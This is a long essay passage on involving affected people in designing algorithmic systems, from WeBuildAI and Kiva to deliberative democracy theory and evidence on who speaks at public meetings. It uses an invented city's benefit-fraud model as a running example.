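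Say there are three pantries, A, B and C, and everyone within a group agrees. The staff rank them A, B, C; the recipient organisations B, C, A; the volunteers B, A, C; and the donors C, B, A. Pantry B then gets 46 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 19 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 143 points, A gets 111 and C gets 46. B wins even though the staff, who have the most voting weight, put A first. Influence is much less equal between individuals than between groups. Three employees share 46 percent of the weight and eight representatives of recipient organisations share 24 percent, so each employee's model has about five times the weight of a recipient representative's.

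A dispatcher sees the top 12 recommendations, with an indication of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

### What changed, and for whom

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had placed over five months in 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality on a scale from 0, where every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, where one organisation gets them all.

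| Measure | Dispatchers | Combined algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These are large improvements, and the shorter drives are a pleasant surprise. However, they come from a simulation, and it is hard to tell how much participation contributed. Choosing recipients at random produced a Gini index of 32, so donations can be spread more evenly without consulting anyone. The shift towards poorer areas more plausibly reflects the participants' values, since random choice does not favour those areas. But Lee and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with one that the staff alone or the researchers alone had designed from the same eight factors.

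The evidence on perceived fairness comes from interviews, in which participants said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups made them see both the algorithm and the charity as fairer. Eight people became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had found out how hard the choices were. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but the volunteers' models showed that many did not. Lee and colleagues had no comparison group, and the eight people who dropped out early gave no final opinion, although their models were still used in the voting.

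One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after she saw that the staff's average model gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because people had made it collectively.

### Making, asking or voting

WeBuildAI mixes several kinds of participation. The researchers gathered input when they chose factors from earlier interviews. Participants co-designed the system when they trained, corrected and chose their own models, since each model is a working part of the final system. A voting rule then produced the combined policy from these separately built models, so participants did not design that policy together.

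Five participants met for an hour to compare models and discuss how much influence each group should have, and the researchers put the same questions to the others in interviews. Lee and colleagues use the word "deliberation" mostly for what a participant does alone while testing her principles against particular cases. Nobody had to justify a weight to someone who disagreed with it. The disappointed volunteer, who did not attend the workshop, could see that the staff valued travel time but had to guess why. An employee might have told her that a donation is wasted if no driver accepts the trip, and she might have replied that volunteers mind long drives less than the staff think.

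There are still good reasons to vote. No committee could meet for each of 100 donations a day, and a confident speaker can't change a stored model's ranking. Voting also suited this group fairly well, because the participants agreed on the main principles and differed over how to balance them. Lee and colleagues suspect that polarised groups might need public deliberation in an open forum as well as voting. Robertson and Salehi argue that if San Francisco families gave weights to features of schools instead of ranking the schools, the community would first have to deliberate about which features to offer.

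### Affected people write their own tests

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked people to invent their own approaches to fairness, whereas the parents and students in Cheng and colleagues' child-welfare study judged approaches that the researchers had described to them. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues recruited 18 people without AI training, 12 of whom had previously had a loan approved, and met each of them individually for about 95 minutes. The study used a simple model that labels people as good or bad credit risks, trained on a well-known German dataset of 1,000 people.

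Each participant first explained in ordinary language what fairness meant. The researchers then introduced eight existing fairness measures as examples rather than as a fixed list of options. Using a prototype, the participant chose features, decided which groups needed protection, and selected, combined or invented measures. If the prototype couldn't handle an idea, a researcher programmed it on the spot. Participants also set the maximum unfairness they would tolerate, usually between 0 and 20 percent, and saw whether the model stayed within it.

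They produced 47 criteria between them.

| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing measure | 15 | Among people who are good risks, the model recognises unskilled workers as often as everyone else |
| Several existing measures combined | 8 | Changing a person's gender never changes the result, *and* men and women get good ratings equally often |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | Among bad risks with short loans, foreign and other workers have an equal chance of a good rating |
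| A rule about how the model decides | 18 | Credit history counts for more than anything else, and gender and age count for nothing |

People who could write their own tests did so in 32 of the 47 cases. Of the 15 criteria that used an existing measure, only two concerned legally protected features (age and gender), and the rest concerned features such as the person's job. The most common kind of criterion was a rule about the decision process, which the usual fairness measures don't cover because they compare results.

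Luo and colleagues have shown that people without training can turn moral ideas into criteria a computer can check. Afterwards, participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts. But a researcher sat beside them, so it is hard to know how many of the criteria they could have produced alone. They were also affected by the model only in a loose sense, since nobody had used it to make decisions about them.

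A real bank would have to reconcile the 47 criteria, but the researchers did not. Even the combined criterion about gender could be hard to satisfy. A model that ignores gender passes the first half, but it may fail the second if the men and women in the data differ in savings or income. Luo and colleagues suggest weighting the criteria or ranking them by priority. Someone would then have to choose the weights, a problem that WeBuildAI put to a vote.

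### Employees speak for borrowers

Kiva is an American nonprofit through which people lend money, often as little as $25, to borrowers around the world. A recommender system influences which borrowers a lender sees. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held three workshops with a narrow group of nine Kiva employees from five departments. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions. Together, participants worked out what fair search results for a new lender and fair emails to an existing one would look like, chose the three factors that mattered most, and discussed who would gain or lose if Kiva prioritized each one.

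The researchers sorted the results using a theory of organisational justice, which distinguishes how people are treated, how decisions are made and who gets what. On treatment, one employee thought a large, clear picture of a smiling face would attract money for reasons unrelated to need, so Kiva could track how photographs and borrowers' characteristics affect funding. On decision-making, employees disagreed about how far Kiva should steer lenders. One warned against "playing God" and wanted to give lenders good filters, while another proposed rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls. Kiva could monitor how many lenders search for themselves and how many rely on recommendations. For outcomes, the proposed indicators included funding rates by region and type of borrower, and people's own views of whether the result was fair.

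Every workshop agreed on three indicators but found no way to combine them into an overall verdict, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues consider this acceptable, since they want the indicators to start conversations among staff. They planned to put the indicators on a dashboard but had not yet built it.

No borrower or lender took part. Employees spoke for the groups they dealt with at work. They clearly knew a lot about these groups, but their view of borrowers' interests also suited Kiva. Several argued that keeping lenders engaged is fair to borrowers, because more lending means more funded loans. That may well be true on average, but a borrower whose loan never reached the first page might not think it fair, and one employee admitted that the policy privileges some loans over others. The researchers give understandable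 reasons for leaving out both groups. They had no access to lenders' details, and involving borrowers in dozens of countries raises problems of language, logistics and ethics. They suggest that local partners could help in future.

WeBuildAI had a similar gap. The people who eat the donated food did not build models, and staff of the recipient organisations represented them. Lee and colleagues had interviewed some food recipients in an earlier study, so the interviews included people whom the co-design left out. Such gaps are probably common, because co-design takes several sessions and some understanding of how the service works, and the people with the most at stake may be short of time or hard to contact.

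### Arguing over a model, and owning one

*Deliberating with AI* (Zhang, Walker and colleagues, 2023) tests the limits of co-design with a web tool for groups that have to agree on how to select people. Faculty and students at a university used it to examine graduate admissions. They explored data on past decisions, chose features, and trained and evaluated models, alternating between private reflection and discussion throughout. The aim was to improve human decisions, so the group did not need to deploy any of its models. A model trained on past admissions shows what earlier committees rewarded, which gives people something concrete to argue about.

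People can use a model in a public argument in the same way. Robertson and Salehi recount that in 2014 a doctoral student showed San Francisco's school officials a simulation of a proposal to give local students higher priority. The simulation suggested that the change would make access to good schools less equal, and the officials rejected the proposal.

The admissions discussions were much closer to political deliberation than WeBuildAI was, because participants gave reasons and heard replies. But they were still co-design, since the discussion was not public and Zhang and colleagues intend the tool for members of one organisation, which excludes the applicants it has rejected. Such a group can advise an admissions committee very well, but its agreement gives rejected applicants no particular reason to accept the criteria.

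In the other kind of project, the community runs everything. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries that works on machine translation for African languages. It set no entry requirements, and members moved between roles such as supplying sentences, building models and judging translations. They voted on meeting agendas. The community produced 46 benchmarks, including some for translation from English into 39 African languages.

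In 2018, the Māori community in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in te reo Māori in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. It then refused to share the data with companies, arguing that sharing it would let outsiders with no connection to the language shape its future. It also drew up protocols that reserve the data for projects that directly benefit Māori.

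The term "co-design" fits these projects poorly because it assumes a design team that invites other people in, whereas here the participants are the team. They can decide whether to build at all, which brings them closer to the old Scandinavian aim than most projects that use its name. But the participants also need to own the results. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could profit from Masakhane's open data and tools and return little to the speakers. Even a community vote doesn't settle who may speak for a language when many thousands of its speakers never joined the project.

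### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) are much more sceptical in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They share Simson and colleagues' worry about "participation-washing" and have seen it in other fields, such as international development, where agencies have relied on manufactured consent. Birhane and colleagues find an older precedent in 1920s Africa, where British colonial rulers claimed legitimacy by governing through local chiefs.

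Sloane and colleagues distinguish three forms of participation. *Participation as work* includes people few would call participants, such as the crowdworkers who labelled millions of photographs for ImageNet, a dataset behind much of image recognition, and web users who classify pictures to prove they are human. They improve the product, often without pay or meaningful consent. *Participation as consultation* is a short project in which designers ask people for their views and then leave. It can be done just for show, especially where a city requires a workshop before it grants a permit. *Participation as justice* is a long partnership that tries to change the conditions that cause harm. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can do this while profiting from data extraction.

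The critics ask companies to obtain consent, let people opt out and pay them for their work. They accept short consultations as well as long partnerships, provided organisers design the consultations for the particular setting and ask the right people. Delgado and colleagues, whose 2023 survey the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, likewise want researchers to stop treating participation as all or nothing. A project should state the purpose of participation and show that its methods and the scope of people's input fit that purpose.

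Evidence also suggests that limited participation improves systems. In *Is a Seat at the Table Enough?* (2023), teachers and students helped specify the data for educational models. Participants in every session agreed that involving people this early reveals priorities and possible harms. This is the participants' opinion, and the groups tended to identify further possibilities instead of settling on a design. Still, a team that hears about a harm before collecting the data can address it with little work. Without participation, WeBuildAI's staff would probably have continued to overestimate how much volunteers disliked driving.

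The critics' point about scale is harder to answer. Companies make money from machine learning by taking a product to new places at little extra cost, and people in those places had no part in its design. 412 Food Rescue was already extending its way of working to four other cities. If it used the algorithm there too, pantries in San Francisco would receive food according to a balance chosen by 23 people in Pittsburgh. The original participation would still be genuine, but it would offer little guidance for San Francisco. Repeating the process in each city would solve this but take another year's work each time.

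### What co-design takes as given

Co-design works well when participants know things that designers don't and can judge the result by looking at it. Applicants and caseworkers in the invented city could settle the wording of the fraud letter, the layout of the screen and the reasons it shows for a flag. They could also write tests for the model, as Luo's participants did, and agree on which indicators the city should publish. With a tool like the one for admissions, they might find that past investigators had been too suspicious of people who move house often.

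Other decisions are made before participants are involved. Lee's participants could decide how much poverty should count, but the charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm. Kiva's staff started from personalised recommendations, and researchers who surveyed participatory projects found none that let participants reject AI. Birhane and colleagues make a similar point about the *Data Cards Playbook*, a set of exercises for documenting datasets that gives participants defined roles and tasks. The exercises can make a dataset better and more transparent, but participants have little or no room to negotiate what the dataset is for, and someone may use a well-documented dataset to target refugees.

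The organisers also choose the participants and usually make the final decisions. Scandinavian workers could take what they had learned back to a union, but twenty applicants who spend a month working on the city's model have no such organisation unless they create one, and the city can ignore the result.

Even a city that promised to adopt whatever the twenty proposed would face a problem of legitimacy. Birhane and colleagues (six of the seven worked at Google or DeepMind) argue that participation run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics. In a democracy, they say, people are rights-holders to whom decision-makers must answer, and this matters most where the state uses coercion, as it does when it investigates fraud. Even if the workshop produced an excellent rule for choosing whom to investigate, the other 9,980 applicants would still be entitled to ask why twenty people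 they had never met should have decided it for them.

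## Political deliberation and the open public meeting

The 9,980 applicants who took no part in that workshop might accept a rule they dislike if they had a good enough reason. In political deliberation, people try to work out such reasons in public. Philosophers developed the theory as an ideal, and political scientists have since measured how far real meetings fall short of it.

### What makes talk deliberative

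The philosopher Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) describes an association whose members justify its rules through public argument among equals. The members regard their institutions as legitimate to the extent that they make free public deliberation possible. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Fabienne Peter calls Cohen's essay early and very influential.

The German philosopher Habermas (1998) argues that a norm is valid only if everyone it concerns could agree to it as a participant in a practical discussion. He wants an actual discussion because people whose lives differ greatly can't reliably imagine themselves in one another's place. For example, a benefits official who has never waited for a payment may misjudge what a delay does to a family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his book *Between Facts and Norms* develops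 a two-level model of democratic deliberation. Roughly, citizens form opinions in informal debate, and parliaments and courts turn some of those opinions into binding decisions.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to put the theory into practice. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *By the People* describes an American deliberation on health care and education. Nearly a thousand adults met weekly for five weeks in small groups, with trained moderators and balanced briefing materials. They also questioned experts who disagreed with one another.

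Taken together, these accounts suggest five conditions for political deliberation:

- Participants give reasons that others could accept. "I'm sick of paying for cheats" expresses a feeling, while "money lost to fraud can't go to families who qualify" is a reason that an applicant could also hold.
- They have equal standing, so a caseworker's argument doesn't count for more because of her job.
- They have the information they need, such as how many innocent people the model would flag.
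- They are willing to change their minds, though they may not do so.
- They aim at a judgement and address it to someone who can act on it, such as the city council.

Cohen accepts that even ideal discussion may not produce a consensus, in which case people vote. WeBuildAI's participants also voted, through their models, but they did not have to respond to the people they outvoted first.

### Three senses of "open"

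Attendance is open if anyone may come. The agenda is open if participants can raise matters that the organisers didn't choose, including whether the project should exist. A meeting is open to public view if outsiders can find out what participants heard, argued and concluded.

Public meetings differ in who may attend, what they may speak about, and how much outsiders can see. American city councils commonly give the public two chances to speak. According to *PUBLICSPEAK* (2025), a study of how to classify remarks at such meetings, people can generally raise any issue during public comment but must keep to the announced subject during a public hearing. Anyone can attend either one. A panel is deliberately limited to selected participants, and it may be closed to public view too. South Korea's national health insurer used stratified random sampling to choose 30 people from about 2,000 volunteers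 for a day of learning and debate. *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops* reports that the official documents remain closed to the public, so Koreans who weren't chosen can't check how the 30 reached their views.

| | Public hearing | Open deliberative meeting | Randomly selected panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Anyone | Anyone | Only people drawn by lot |
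| Agenda | Usually one proposal | Depends on the organisers, but participants can suggest options to one another | Usually the sponsor's question |
| Public view | Usually open, with speeches on record | Usually open, though somebody has to write down the reasons | Varies, and small-group discussions are often private |
| Do participants answer one another? | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the invented city holds a hearing on its fraud model. An applicant whom investigators wrongly suspected can tell officials about it in front of journalists, and the city can't exclude him on the grounds that he is likely to be awkward. But neither the officials nor the taxpayer who speaks next has to respond to him, and the officials may do most of the talking. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, analysed recordings of 1,565 local government meetings in five American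 cities. The public had a median of 10 percent of the speaking time, and in about a quarter of meetings no member of the public spoke at all. Many of these were committee meetings, and officials have procedural business to get through, so the figures don't measure hearings alone, but they do show that an ordinary meeting leaves little room for conversation.

At an open deliberative meeting, the applicant and the taxpayer could sit at the same table and work out whether random checks would catch enough fraud, and either might learn something. Anyone who suspects that the city has picked a friendly audience can come and see. But the city can't know who will turn up. A taxpayers' association could fill the room, and if the discussion needs a second evening, half the people may be new.

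A panel solves those problems. Its members resemble the population, no association can fill it with its own supporters, and members have days to learn why a model flags innocent people. But an applicant who was wrongly suspected has no right to attend, however much he has to say. The city also usually writes the question. If it asks the panel where to set the threshold, members who would rather drop the model have to persuade the organisers to let them discuss that.

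### From discussion to authority

The case for deliberation claims more than that it produces interesting opinions. It can be set out in four premises:

1. A public decision has authority over people who disagree with it only if they could accept the reasons for it.
2. Officials can't reliably discover which reasons people could accept without letting them argue with one another.
3. In a good deliberation, participants are equal, informed and willing to change their minds, so the outcome depends on reasons instead of power.
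4. The resulting judgement also gives absent people a reason to accept the decision.

If all four hold, a decision that follows deliberation has an authority that one based only on interviews lacks. Interviewees state their opinions without having to defend them to the people who would be worse off if those opinions were acted on.

Someone who cares mainly about results will reject premise 1, because a good discussion beforehand doesn't excuse a model that leads to hundreds of innocent people being harassed, and the lack of one may not matter much if the model works well. Estlund (2006), in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, considers ideal deliberation as a way for a group to reach correct answers. On that view, the city should hold a meeting only if it would lead to better decisions than experts could make after reading good interviews. The philosopher Cristina Lafont points out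 that "deliberative" and "democratic" are different properties, so a commitment to one may conflict with a commitment to the other. For example, a panel of 24 well-briefed people might reason better than a crowded public meeting but be less democratic.

The results-first view is convincing where people agree on what a good result is. But applicants and taxpayers may disagree about whether catching 100 more frauds is worth 900 more needless investigations, and no expert can look up the answer. Winning an election gives the council legal authority to decide, but it is weaker evidence that residents accept this particular decision, since few people choose a councillor for her views on scoring benefit claims.

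Premise 2 is too strong, because Woudstra and colleagues got people to respond to opposing views without a meeting, in a second round of interviews. Deliberation has advantages, such as the chance to press someone for a better answer. *Public Deliberation Process on Patient Perspectives on Health Information Sharing*, a study of cancer patients' preferences, adds that deliberation lets organisers hear from individuals, small groups and the group as a whole. These advantages are reasons to think discussion works better, but they don't show that it is the only method that works.

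Premise 3 describes an ideal, and Cohen himself doubts that it holds where power is very unequal. In a passage reproduced in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), he says that gross inequalities undermine confidence that joint reasoning will prevail. He also thinks that parties who can leave are unlikely to submit to such reasoning. His example is a firm that can cheaply move its investment elsewhere and so has little reason to deliberate with workers about labour standards. A city that can buy the fraud model regardless of what residents conclude is in a similar position. This is a good reason to make the city commit beforehand, perhaps to replying publicly within a fixed time.

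There is also a theoretical difficulty about how much equality to demand, which Peter calls the political egalitarian's dilemma. If a weak standard is enough, many people will lack the means to take part as effective equals. A strong standard would guarantee those means, but somebody would first have to settle contested questions about what people need, which would remove those questions from the deliberation. The city would face this dilemma as soon as it decided whether to pay for an independent statistician to advise the applicants, because a taxpayer might regard that as a political decision and want to argue about it. A partial solution is to start with provisional support and let participants challenge it, although the people who lacked support would be the least able to do so.

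Premise 4 matters most to the 9,980. After an open meeting, the city could tell them that they were free to come, but that is little help to someone who works evenings or doesn't want her neighbours to know about her claim. If it used a panel, it could say that people like them reached this judgement after studying the matter. But people don't gain permission to decide for someone by resembling her, and she hasn't heard the arguments that changed the panel's minds. The city can reduce the gap by publishing the panel's arguments, including the ones that lost. Openness to public view can therefore provide much of what people usually expect from open attendance.

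### Who comes to open meetings

Massachusetts requires public bodies to keep detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston record speakers' names and addresses. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) used these minutes to identify 3,123 people who spoke about housing developments at planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns between 2015 and 2017. They matched 2,580 of them to the voter file. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) used speech recognition and language models to study over 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities, and matched more than 100,000 speakers to voter records.

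| | Massachusetts: speakers | Massachusetts: others | California: speakers | California: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 43% | 51% | 48% | 53% |
| Homeowners | 78% | 61% | 74% | 70% |
| White, non-Hispanic | No data | No data | 62% | 46% |

The "others" are registered voters, who do not perfectly represent the public. The Massachusetts figures for homeowners come from only 85 speakers in one town, Arlington, and from the town's residents.

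Few people speak at council meetings, and those who do are unusual. In California, about one registered voter in 1,000 addresses a council in a given year. At that rate, about ten of the invented city's 10,000 applicants would speak each year, and they might raise unrelated issues such as parking.

The Massachusetts speakers' opinions were also unrepresentative. They opposed the proposed housing in 63 percent of comments and supported it in 15 percent. Yet in 2010, 56 percent of voters in the same places chose to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable homes. In Cambridge, where 80 percent voted to keep it, only 40 percent of comments favoured new housing. The comparison is imperfect, since a person can consistently support the law and object to a particular building. Even so, a planning board that treated the speakers as representative of the town would probably have been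 badly misled.

Einstein and colleagues attribute the pattern to who gains and who loses. The drawbacks of new housing fall on neighbours, who are notified by post, while many of the people who would live there still live elsewhere. Older people and men were more likely to speak, but age and sex didn't explain who was opposed, so bringing in more young women would not be enough to balance the opinions. Some speakers also had money and expertise. A man in Foxborough commissioned his own traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars. A benefit applicant is unlikely to bring a private audit of the fraud model to a meeting.

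A meeting about welfare fraud may not be biased in the same direction. Harm is concentrated on wrongly suspected applicants, as it is on the neighbours of a building site, so on this theory they should be eager to attend. But they may not know that a model scored them, and speaking would identify them as claimants. The meeting could easily have organised advocates on one side, angry taxpayers on the other and hardly anyone who has been suspected of fraud.

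Making meetings easier to attend seems to help less than hoped. During the pandemic, 96 of the Californian cities let people speak by live video or telephone, and 61 of them later stopped. Martin and Venugopal compared cities that ended remote access at different times and found that ending it reduced the number of speakers but didn't clearly change what kinds of people spoke. A video link may therefore bring the city more speakers, but not many from the groups that are missing now.

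### Who talks once they are there

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) tested whether people who are formally equal get an equal say. They put 470 people into 94 groups of five, each with zero to five women. Each group had to choose the "most just" way to share out money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. A dice roll determined whether the decision required a majority or unanimity. The groups talked without a moderator for about 25 minutes on average, and microphones recorded how long each person spoke.

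An equal share of the talking time would be 20 percent per person. The table shows the average share per woman and per man in each kind of mixed group.

| Group | Majority rule: woman, man | Unanimity: woman, man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 woman, 4 men | 13.0%, 21.8% | 17.9%, 20.5% |
| 2 women, 3 men | 16.6%, 22.2% | 17.6%, 21.6% |
| 3 women, 2 men | 16.3%, 25.5% | 17.3%, 24.0% |
| 4 women, 1 man | 20.4%, 18.3% | 17.8%, 28.9% |

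Karpowitz and colleagues found that a lone woman in a group using majority rule spoke for about 60 percent as long as each of the men. Under unanimity, her share was much closer to theirs. They think this is because a unanimous group needs everyone's agreement and comes to expect everyone to be heard. But unanimity also helped a lone man, who spoke for nearly 29 percent of the time in a group with four women. Women did best under majority rule when they were a large majority.

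Talking time mattered because members tended to name those who spoke more as the most influential. In a related analysis, *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that when women were few and groups decided by majority rule, women had a negative balance of interruptions. These women then lost influence in others' eyes and in their own.

The experiment is unusually careful, but there were only six to ten groups of each type and all the participants were white and non-Hispanic. It is a guess, though a reasonable one, that benefit applicants outnumbered by taxpayers would behave like women outnumbered by men. If so, the city might ask a mixed group for a report that every member can sign. But if the city is already using the model and will keep it unless the group agrees on a change, requiring unanimity lets one stubborn supporter of the model block everyone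 else.

### What discussion does to people's views

The best trial of whether deliberation informs people is *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015). In it, 1,338 people in four places in the United States considered whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits. The researchers randomly assigned them to deliberation or to a control group that only read the background materials. They then randomly assigned each deliberator to one of four formats, choosing only from those the person was able and willing to attend. Everyone took the same seven-question knowledge test before and after.

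| Format | Length | Average gain on the knowledge test (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 1 hour | 8.1 |
| Online deliberative poll | 5 hours over four weeks | 10.7 |
| Two meetings with online discussion in between | 6 hours | 11.6 |
| One short meeting | 2 hours | 12.5 |
| Citizens' panel | 20 hours over three days | 17.2 |

Only the short meeting and the citizens' panel beat reading by a statistically significant margin. Carman and colleagues emphasise that deliberators as a whole gained about 50 percent more than readers. On a test of seven questions, that is an extra third of a correct answer, a real but modest effect. The two-hour meeting's result is encouraging for a city with little money, although the significance tests compare each format only with reading.

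Attitudes also moved a little. Deliberators came to attach slightly more importance to knowing the medical evidence. Only the citizens' panel shifted on the harder question of whether evidence should outweigh preferences, from 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, while readers stayed at 2.9. No format produced a significant shift on a case about heart surgery for children, in which participants weighed a distant hospital's better results against personal care close to home. Carman and colleagues attribute this to the case's complexity. The surgery case is also the one most like the fraud model, since people could know all the facts and still value different things. The result is a reason not to expect a meeting to resolve a conflict of values, but it doesn't show that the discussion was useless, because average attitudes can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions or learn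 to give better reasons.

The trial can't show that deliberation is better than interviews or focus groups, because it included neither. It also didn't examine how the results affect policymakers' decisions. Carman and colleagues left that question for future research, and found only a few case studies that had looked at it.

Changes of view may not last either. PolicyEd, an educational site, describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats discussed policy together. Among those with the strongest policy beliefs, Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from 5 to 29 on a 100-point scale, and Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose from 8 to 24. A year later, most participants had gone back to their old feelings and policy views. The survey took place during a presidential campaign and a pandemic, which probably contributed. Participants who had started with little interest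 in politics did remain more engaged in civic life than comparable people who hadn't taken part. An election result keeps its authority when voters later change their minds, and a panel's judgement may too. But the city would be wise to record the panel's reasons while members still remember them, and to ask again if the model changes.

### Does deliberation favour the powerful?

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that participation isn't equal if some kinds of people routinely speak more than others. The speaking-time experiment later gave her a good deal of support. Her other objection, which would apply even with equal speaking time, was that audiences tend to recognise calm, general and unemotional speech as reasonable, and privileged people have had more practice at it. An applicant who cries while describing a home visit may lose the argument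 to a calmer speaker despite having the best evidence in the room. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people tell their own story without first turning it into a proposal for the common good.

Nancy Fraser, in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), objected to the idea that people can set aside differences in status and talk as if they were equals. She argued that this pretence usually helps the dominant group because it makes the inequality harder to mention. She also questioned who decides what counts as a public matter. Domestic violence was generally considered a private problem until feminists, arguing first among themselves, persuaded others that it was a common concern. A chair who tells an applicant that her humiliation is "a matter for the complaints office" may also be treating a common concern as a private one.

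In *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001), the political theorist Iris Marion Young (not the Meg Young of the Paris essay) imagined an activist who refuses to join the discussion. The activist thinks that official meetings take unjust institutions for granted and offer a choice only between details, and that taking part would make the result look fair. If the city will discuss only the threshold, a claimant who objects to scoring may reasonably prefer to protest outside.

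These are serious objections, but the alternatives have similar problems. Interviewers can also mistake confidence for knowledge, and a city that holds no meeting leaves the decision to people who are already powerful. Protest can put abolishing the model on the agenda, but someone still has to decide, and the activist presumably wants whoever decides to listen to her reasons. The objections are most damaging to meetings that invite everyone, provide no support and then treat the outcome as the public's view.

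### Does a random sample drown out the people most affected?

Random selection corrects some of the bias in who attends but creates the problem that Young calls dilution. Suppose the invented city has 500,000 residents and draws a panel of 100. On average, the panel will include two of the year's 10,000 applicants. It has only about a 13 percent chance of including any of the 700 people whom the city investigated needlessly. Even a kind and attentive panel may therefore spend three days discussing an experience that none of its members has had.

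Young would consult the people most at risk first, accepting that they don't represent everyone but expecting their input to produce specific changes that also protect everybody else. This argument is persuasive for many faults. If applicants point out that the model flags people who have recently moved house, fixing this helps future applicants and saves investigators' time. The argument works less well where interests conflict. Applicants could reasonably ask for a threshold so high that most fraud goes undetected, and taxpayers would want a say in that.

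### Remedies that organisers have tried

Organisers have known about both problems for a long time. *Addressing Power Imbalances in Deliberation* (Obuobi, 2025), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, describes several of their responses. These include providing free childcare and transport, and recruiting through people a community already trusts. During the discussion, facilitators often encourage storytelling and accept testimony as a proper contribution, much as Sanders wanted.

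Another remedy is to let disadvantaged people meet separately first, in groups known as enclaves, where they have time to compare experiences and find words for a common interest. Fraser had described a similar process among feminists, who developed terms such as "sexual harassment" in their own circles. Karpowitz and colleagues offer some experimental support. Women in all-female groups spoke longer on average than women in mixed groups with a female majority, while men gained no clear benefit from all-male groups.

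Every member of a 2006 panel on wireless broadband in Silicon Valley belonged to at least one disadvantaged group, such as elderly, disabled or low-income residents. The members questioned experts, deliberated and produced clear recommendations. Obuobi reports that they came to see themselves as representatives of underserved communities but were different enough from one another to avoid groupthink.

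That variety was probably important. According to *Public deliberations*, a research summary from County Health Rankings, facilitated discussions among diverse people are more likely to reduce polarisation than unfacilitated ones among similar people. An enclave of applicants who have all had a bad investigation might come out angrier and more certain, sometimes with good reason. But if the city wants a judgement that taxpayers can also accept, it has to follow the enclave with a mixed meeting, and someone should moderate both.

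The organisers of Australia's 2001 deliberative poll on reconciliation with Indigenous Australians gave Indigenous people both extra seats and separate meetings. Indigenous people made up about 2.5 percent of the population, so an ordinary random sample of 300 would have included seven or eight of them. The organisers instead placed randomly selected Indigenous participants in half of the small groups. Beforehand, they held regional meetings where Indigenous people identified feasible policies and helped write the poll's questions. Obuobi reports greater differences in policy positions in the groups with Indigenous members than in those without. The organisers concluded that a critical mass of disempowered participants adds something to deliberation.

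The invented city could copy this by reserving 20 seats on its panel for people it had investigated and inviting them to meet on their own first, with a promise not to pass their names to the benefits office. It would then have to decide how to count their votes. If they count like everyone else's, a taxpayer can object that the panel no longer mirrors the city. Otherwise, the applicants would educate the other members but have no share in the judgement. The city could publish the result with and without the reserved seats to show whether they changed it. If they did, the council would have to explain which result it followed and why.

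## How projects consult people and why open meetings are rare

Most machine-learning teams described in research papers choose some people, ask them once about part of a system, and decide on their own what to do with the answers. Few of these teams have to decide how to count votes from reserved seats. Catalogues that include civic and community projects show a quite different picture. None of these catalogues counts open deliberative meetings, so the claim that such meetings are rare is an inference.

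### What 80 research papers let people do

In 2023, Delgado and colleagues published the most useful early count of how AI projects involve people. They searched a large library of computing research and the main AI conferences for papers that describe designing an AI system with participatory methods, then coded what each of 80 projects let people do.

| What happened in the project | Projects out of 80 |
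|---|---|
| People could shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leads chose the participants | 74 |
| The team elicited preferences or values, for example through interviews, surveys or storyboards | 68 |
| The team met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| People could shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| People had a say in the model, such as its features or threshold | 8 |
| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 |
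| People could rule out AI | 0 |

Of the 68 teams that elicited preferences or values, 57 engaged people only once. If the invented city followed this pattern, applicants would discuss how flags are explained on the caseworker's screen, but would have only about a one-in-ten chance of discussing the threshold that triggers them.

The zero at the bottom is less informative than it looks because Delgado and colleagues included only papers that describe the design of an AI system. If residents had persuaded a city not to build one, there would have been no design to describe, so the project would be very unlikely to appear in the sample. The eight projects in which people could shape the system's purpose are a better guide to how often participants come close to deciding whether to build it.

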